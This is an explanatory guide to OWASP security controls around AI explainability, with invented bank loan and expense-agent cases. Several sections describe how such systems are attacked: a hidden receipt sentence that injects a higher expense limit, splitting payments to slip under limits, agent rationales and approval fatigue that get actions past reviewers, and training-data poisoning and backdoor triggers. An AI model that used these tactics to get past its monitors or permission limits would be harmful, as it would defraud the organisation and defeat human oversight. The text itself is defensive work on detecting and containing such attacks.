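Stricter checks on applications protect the bank from dishonest applicants, whatever its refusal letters reveal. Explanations often need to be backed by controls like these, because an explanation can't stop a model from acting. OWASP places #EXPLAINABILITY in a group of seven controls that limit the damage once an attack or a mistake has got past the other defences.

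Within this group, #AI TRANSPARENCY and #EXPLAINABILITY inform people, while #MODEL ALIGNMENT trains and instructs the model to behave as intended. The other four controls supervise the model, restrict what it can do, test it for changes and measure its bias. Explanations can help with all four but can't replace any of them.

### Oversight

#OVERSIGHT means that people or automated rules watch what an AI system does and respond, for example by correcting an output, halting the system or passing the case to a person. OWASP recommends showing a human reviewer the action an agent wants to take, its stated rationale, relevant earlier actions, the likely impact, and whether anyone can undo the action. Of these, the rationale is the least reliable, because the agent under supervision writes it. OWASP therefore warns against letting an agent's claims of urgency reach the reviewer unfiltered.

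When the bank's expense agent proposes to reject the 84-euro dinner, the screen could first show the amount, the policy limit and the agent's tool calls, all taken from the record. The agent's explanation would come last, labelled as its own account, so the reviewer can check it against those facts.

Software can make part of this comparison for every claim. OWASP recommends comparing an agent's stated intent with its actual tool calls. It describes a mismatch as a "high-confidence indicator" of corrupted reasoning or of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. If the stated intent is to read the travel policy but the agent changes an employee's bank details, the software should stop it. Some mismatches are innocent, such as when an agent can't open a receipt and reasonably tries another tool, so people should review most mismatches before concluding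 that there was an attack.

Agreement between intent and action is weaker evidence. In the rejected claim, the agent had retrieved the policy it cited, so comparing its intent with its actions would have missed the influence of the reviewer's comment, which only the reruns exposed. For high-impact decisions, OWASP suggests having a separate model, preferably from a different family, check the reasoning. The second model may detect a contradiction, but it can't detect an influence the first model left out if it is given only the stated reasoning.

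Explanations can also contribute to approval fatigue, which sets in when people have to approve many actions that are mostly in order. Explanations give reviewers more to read, and after fifty unremarkable ones a reviewer may stop reading them. OWASP advises grouping low-impact approvals and flagging sessions in which the approval rate is far above its usual level. Suppose a loan officer normally confirms 90% of the model's refusals. If the files are typical and independent, the chance of confirming 60 in a row is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Such a run justifies a second look at some of the files, though it doesn't prove carelessness.

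OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends testing whether urgency, confusion or approval fatigue can get an action past reviewers who would normally stop it. The bank could test for approval fatigue by placing some of the planted files from its user test at the end of a long series of routine ones. An explanation that helps officers find errors in the first ten files may not help by the sixtieth.

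### Least model privilege

#LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE limits what a model can do and which data it can reach. Suppose an employee hides a sentence in a receipt stating that the expense limit is now 3,000 euros. The agent approves a claim for 2,400 euros and explains, "The amount is within the current limit." A clerk might believe this. But if the payment system accepts no more than 100 euros per claim from the agent, it will refuse the payment, however convincing the explanation is.

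This works only if the limit is outside the agent's control. OWASP advises organisations to enforce permissions in separate software and to tell the agent only whether an action is allowed. A hidden sentence might override a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions. For the same reason, the payment system should never accept the agent's explanation as grounds for an exception.

An attacker could instead split the 2,400 euros into 25 claims of 96 euros, each of which the agent is allowed to pay. OWASP recommends keeping a running total for the session and blocking the sequence once the total exceeds a limit. The bank would also need limits per employee and per month, since the claims might arrive in different sessions.

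Permissions don't prevent mistakes within the agent's authority, as OWASP acknowledges. For example, the agent is allowed to reject claims, so it can wrongly reject an 84-euro dinner, and the employee needs an accurate explanation to contest that decision. Explanations can help people find the harm that permissions limit but don't prevent.

The software that produces explanations should also have few privileges. It needs to read applications and run the model on altered copies, but it does not need to change a decision, pay out a loan or send a letter without a separate check.

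### Continuous validation

#CONTINUOUS VALIDATION usually measures a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test cases, but the bank could also calculate attributions for those cases with every new version. A shift in the attributions may reveal a change that accuracy hides.

Suppose the bank adds the applicant's branch as a fourth feature. Someone then tampers with the training data, and the retrained model adds 0.30 to the score of anyone from branch 14. Applicants from that branch who have both high debt and a late payment now score 0.50 or 0.60 and get the loan. The test set has 1,000 applications. Five come from branch 14, and two of those five have both problems. The table compares three things the bank could monitor, using an applicant from another branch as the reference input.

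| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that changed | – | 2 of 1,000 |
| Average attribution for the branch | 0 | 0.0015 |
| Largest attribution for the branch | 0 | 0.30 |

The changed decisions shift accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation, and the change in the average attribution is hardly easier to notice. Only the largest attribution makes the tampering obvious, so the bank should monitor extreme values as well as averages.

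If the test set had no applications from branch 14, all three measures would stay the same. OWASP warns that continuous validation is typically unsuitable for detecting backdoors, because attackers design them to respond to inputs that test sets don't normally contain. Adding attributions doesn't fix this, because the attributions cover only the same test cases.

Attributions can also shift when the model has not changed. With all applicants as the reference, the late payment contributes −0.25 to the refused applicant's score if 10% of applicants have a late payment. If a recession raised that share to 30% and the bank updated its reference data, the contribution would shrink to −0.19 under the same formula. To avoid false alarms, the bank should keep the reference input fixed when it compares versions. It should also measure how much attributions normally vary, for instance by retraining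 the model several times on data it trusts.

OWASP's responses to abnormal behaviour range from investigating the cause to returning to an earlier version or disabling the system. A shift in attributions alone justifies an investigation but rarely more, because retraining can shift weight between correlated features without changing any decision. OWASP also recommends storing test data separately from the training data and the model. The bank should store its saved attributions separately too, or an attacker who changes the model could also change the attributions used for comparison.

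### Unwanted bias testing

Explanations can suggest where to look for discrimination, but they can't show whether it exists. Suppose the loan model refuses applicants who have both a high debt and a late payment, and that these are 5% of applicants in group A and 10% in group B. The model has no feature for group membership, and every refusal letter accurately lists the debt and the late payment. An auditor would discover the difference between the groups only by counting refusals in each group, which is what #UNWANTED BIAS TESTING requires.

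The explanations show that every refusal depended on a late payment, so the auditor might then check whether the credit bureau records false late payments more often for group B. If it does, correcting the records would help more than changing the model's weights. Even if the records are accurate, the bank still has to consider whether the difference is lawful and justified, which it can't determine from attributions.

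An explanation can also raise the first suspicion of bias. Novack, in *Why “The AI Explained It” Isn't Good Enough*, describes a medical model that had learned to penalise patients from poorer neighbourhoods through their postcodes. He says the case is not hypothetical, but he names no hospital or system, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence. A high attribution for a postcode would be a good reason to run a bias test, but a low one would not justify skipping it, because other features may carry the same information.

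OWASP includes bias testing among its security controls because an attack on a model can cause bias. A sudden difference in refusal rates after retraining could be a security incident, so the bank's fairness and security staff should see each other's results.

### Explanations in a security assessment

OWASP claims in its #EXPLAINABILITY entry that explanations can help assessors evaluate a model's security risks. Good evidence supports this when a model relies on an artefact, a pattern in the data that has nothing to do with the task. For example, LIME revealed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

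In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment on detecting Android malware in which the harmless apps came from Google's app store and the malicious ones from other markets. A web address belonging to Google's store became one of the most important features, so the detector had partly learned where an app came from. They also applied relevance propagation to a neural network that looks for software vulnerabilities. The method assigned high relevance to tokens such as brackets, which occur in safe and vulnerable code alike. An attacker who knew that a model relied on such artefacts could try to disguise malicious code by adding or removing them.

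In these cases, an expert could recognise the artefact as soon as the explanation pointed to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested the harder case, where the person doesn't know what to look for. They trained image models to rely on planted artefacts, then examined whether explanations would reveal them. The methods they tested were ineffective at this, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it didn't.

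These results are compatible. An explanation can confirm or rule out a specific suspicion if the assessor then changes the suspected feature and reruns the model. It is much less reliable for finding problems nobody has suspected, and a set of explanations that reveals no problem is weak evidence that none exists.

Triggers that an attacker plants during training are harder still to detect, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so other harmful behaviours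 may be harder to plant.

If one in 10,000 of the bank's applications contains a planted trigger, an assessor who reads explanations of 500 random applications has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 explanations. Complaints won't help either, because an applicant who uses a trigger to get a loan has no reason to complain. The bank should therefore include approvals in its samples, particularly those of applications that resemble refused ones.

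The assessor's task is much easier with a readable model. In the branch example, the formula would contain the term "+0.30 for branch 14", and an assessor could question it without seeing an application from that branch. OWASP's claim is therefore strongest for a small readable model. For an opaque one, the bank can test the claim by planting an artefact in a copy of the model and giving assessors both the altered and clean copies, without telling them which is which. The bank can then measure how often assessors find the artefact and how often they report one that doesn't exist.

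### A record that reproduces one decision

To investigate a single decision, the bank has to reproduce both the decision and its explanation. #MONITOR USE, the OWASP control for logging, covers most of what the bank needs to reproduce the decision. OWASP's *Input threats* lists details that logs may include, such as the input, preprocessing steps, model version, time, any errors and the output. HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, has a similar requirement that adds the user's account and the origin of the request.

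Neither list covers how the organisation produced an explanation. As the refused applicant's Shapley values showed, changing the reference input can remove the debt from the reasons altogether. The bank therefore needs a longer record:

| Field | Entry for the refused applicant | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, with a copy of the model | Staff may explain an old decision with a new model |
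| Input | I = 1, D = 1, L = 1; debt of 24,000 euros; source of each entry | Nobody can rerun the decision or trace a false entry |
| Score | 0.30 | Nobody can confirm that a rerun matches |
| Threshold | 0.50 | A later threshold may suggest a different decision |
| Explanation method | Shapley values, with the software version | Another method may give other reasons |
| Settings | All possible orders, no grouping | The same method may give other amounts |
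| Reference input | Best possible applicant (1,0,0) | The debt may disappear from the reasons |
| Seed | None, because the calculation is exact | A sampled explanation may change when staff repeat it |
| Explanation | Income 0, debt −0.25, late payment −0.25 | Nobody can check the letter against it |
| Recipient | Applicant, by letter; date and full text | Nobody knows what the applicant learned |

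The version number is of little use without the model, so the bank has to keep each old version working for as long as someone may contest its decisions. The expense agent needs its own fuller record of instructions and tool results. This record makes it possible to rerun a decision, but the agent may give a different answer.

Privacy rules can conflict with the need for a full record. SE-ML's *Log Production Predictions with the Model's Version and Input Data* calls tracing decisions without the input data "almost inconceivable". By contrast, a Japanese edition of the logging chapter in OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, *監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, says that systems should by default log a hash of the input but not the content of prompts and responses. A hash, which is a short code calculated from data, can confirm that a stored application is the one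 the model received, but nobody can rerun the model on it.

The bank can satisfy both needs by keeping the hash in its general log and the full application in a separate store with stricter access. The hash alone doesn't protect the applicant's privacy, because the loan model has only eight possible inputs and anyone who knows the format can hash all eight and see which one matches. Computing the hash with a secret key would prevent this.

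The bank also has to show that nobody has altered the record. OWASP describes a signed receipt that covers the input, the output and the processing context, with a time stamp from an independent authority. A signature on the output alone proves little, because an AI model can give different outputs for the same input. If the bank includes the explanation's settings in the signed context, it can't change the reference input after a complaint without detection. The receipt shows what the bank recorded and when, but not whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

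### From complaint to finding

Suppose the refused applicant writes that they have never paid late. The bank first suspends routine log deletion for this case, a step OWASP recommends so that investigators don't lose evidence. It then retrieves the record and verifies the signature.

An analyst reruns version 3.2 on the stored application and gets 0.30, below the recorded threshold of 0.50. The recalculated explanation again gives −0.25 each for the debt and the late payment, the same two facts the letter named. So the bank has the right model and input, and its explanation was faithful. If the rerun had produced any other score, the analyst would have had to explain why before going further, because the fault might be in the record or the model file.

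The analyst next checks whether the payment was late. The applicant's bank statement shows that the June instalment arrived on time, and the credit bureau confirms that it attached another person's late payment to the file. With L set to 0, the score is 0.60. The bank corrects the entry and approves the loan.

The investigation shouldn't stop there, because the record shows that the false entry arrived in a bulk delivery from the bureau. In this invented case, the delivery contained 212 false late payments, and 37 of the people affected also had high debt. The model refused all 37 and would approve them all if the entries were corrected. The other 175 people got their loans, but their scores were 0.20 too low, which matters if the bank used the scores to set interest rates.

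A security assessor then asks whether somebody planted the entries. The access log shows one automated import and no manual changes, and the bureau traces the problem to a faulty matching rule. OWASP advises investigators to separate established facts from inference and to note gaps in the evidence. The finding could read: "The bureau's data were wrong, and the model processed them as designed. We found no sign of tampering at the bank. We have not examined the bureau's own systems."

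Continuous validation could not have caught this error, because the model had not changed. Permissions would not have helped either, since the model is allowed to refuse loans. The applicant learned from the explanation which entry to dispute, and the record let the bank find the other 36 people, who might never have complained.

### An assessor's checklist

An assessor can test whether the control works by asking for specific evidence and looking for particular signs of failure.

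| What to check | Evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named person for each type of explanation | Everyone assumes that another department checks the letters |
| Reproducibility | The assessor picks 20 past decisions and reruns each decision and explanation | A score differs without a reason, or an old model no longer runs |
| Faithfulness | Reruns on altered applications for each statement in the letter | The letter predicts an approval, but the model still refuses |
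| Choice of reasons | A dated rule for the method and the reference input | Staff choose them after seeing the result |
| Effect on officers | Acceptance rates for right and planted wrong recommendations | The bank has only asked officers whether they trust the system |
| Use to applicants | Volunteers find and dispute a false entry | Volunteers believe the refusal was about income |
| Disclosure | A sample of what each group of recipients actually gets | Anonymous users receive exact scores or slopes |
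| Permissions | A forbidden payment request with a persuasive reason, sent directly to the payment system | The payment goes through |
| Changes over time | Attributions for fixed cases, including the largest values | The bank tracks only averages, or changes the reference input between versions |
| Hidden behaviour | Results of the planted-artefact test, and a sample of approvals | The report treats ordinary explanations as proof that there is no backdoor |

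In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the ICO also asks organisations to make clear who is responsible for validating explainability. For systems whose output varies, OWASP recommends reporting rates instead of a single pass or fail. For example, the assessor might write that reruns supported the expense agent's stated reason in 17 of 20 sampled rejections. OWASP also tells testers to report anything they did not test as a finding, so a bank that has never tested its letters on volunteers should record that in the relevant row instead of leaving it blank.

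The repository for OWASP's AI Testing Guide, a separate project from the AI Exchange, lists 32 tests, including AITG-APP-14, "Testing for Explainability and Interpretability". A set of instructions for AI agents by mastepanoski, in *owasp-ai-testing*, summarises this test in five steps: request explanations, evaluate their quality and faithfulness, test whether they match the model's behaviour, assess whether non-technical users can understand them, and verify that an audit trail exists. An assessor should cite OWASP's original, because this summary is a third party's wording and counts 44 tests in the guide instead of 32.

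The checklist covers the same topics as these five steps, plus how the bank chose its reference input, what explanations reveal to attackers, and whether permissions hold when an explanation is false. The guide has separate tests for some related risks, including overreliance, model extraction and membership inference. According to mastepanoski's summary, the overreliance test checks whether the interface shows uncertainty, carries disclaimers and prompts users to verify important outputs. Officers could still accept most of the wrong recommendations from an interface that does all of this, so the bank would also need its own user test.

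Novack instead proposes a scorecard called SCORE. It rates explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they are sound (true to the model), consistent, useful for improving the system, readable and easy to obtain, and then averages the five ratings. He argues that a lack of soundness would show in the score even if the explanation were readable, but an explanation that got 1 for soundness and 5 for everything else would still average 4.2. The bank should require every explanation to be sound, however clear and consistent it is.
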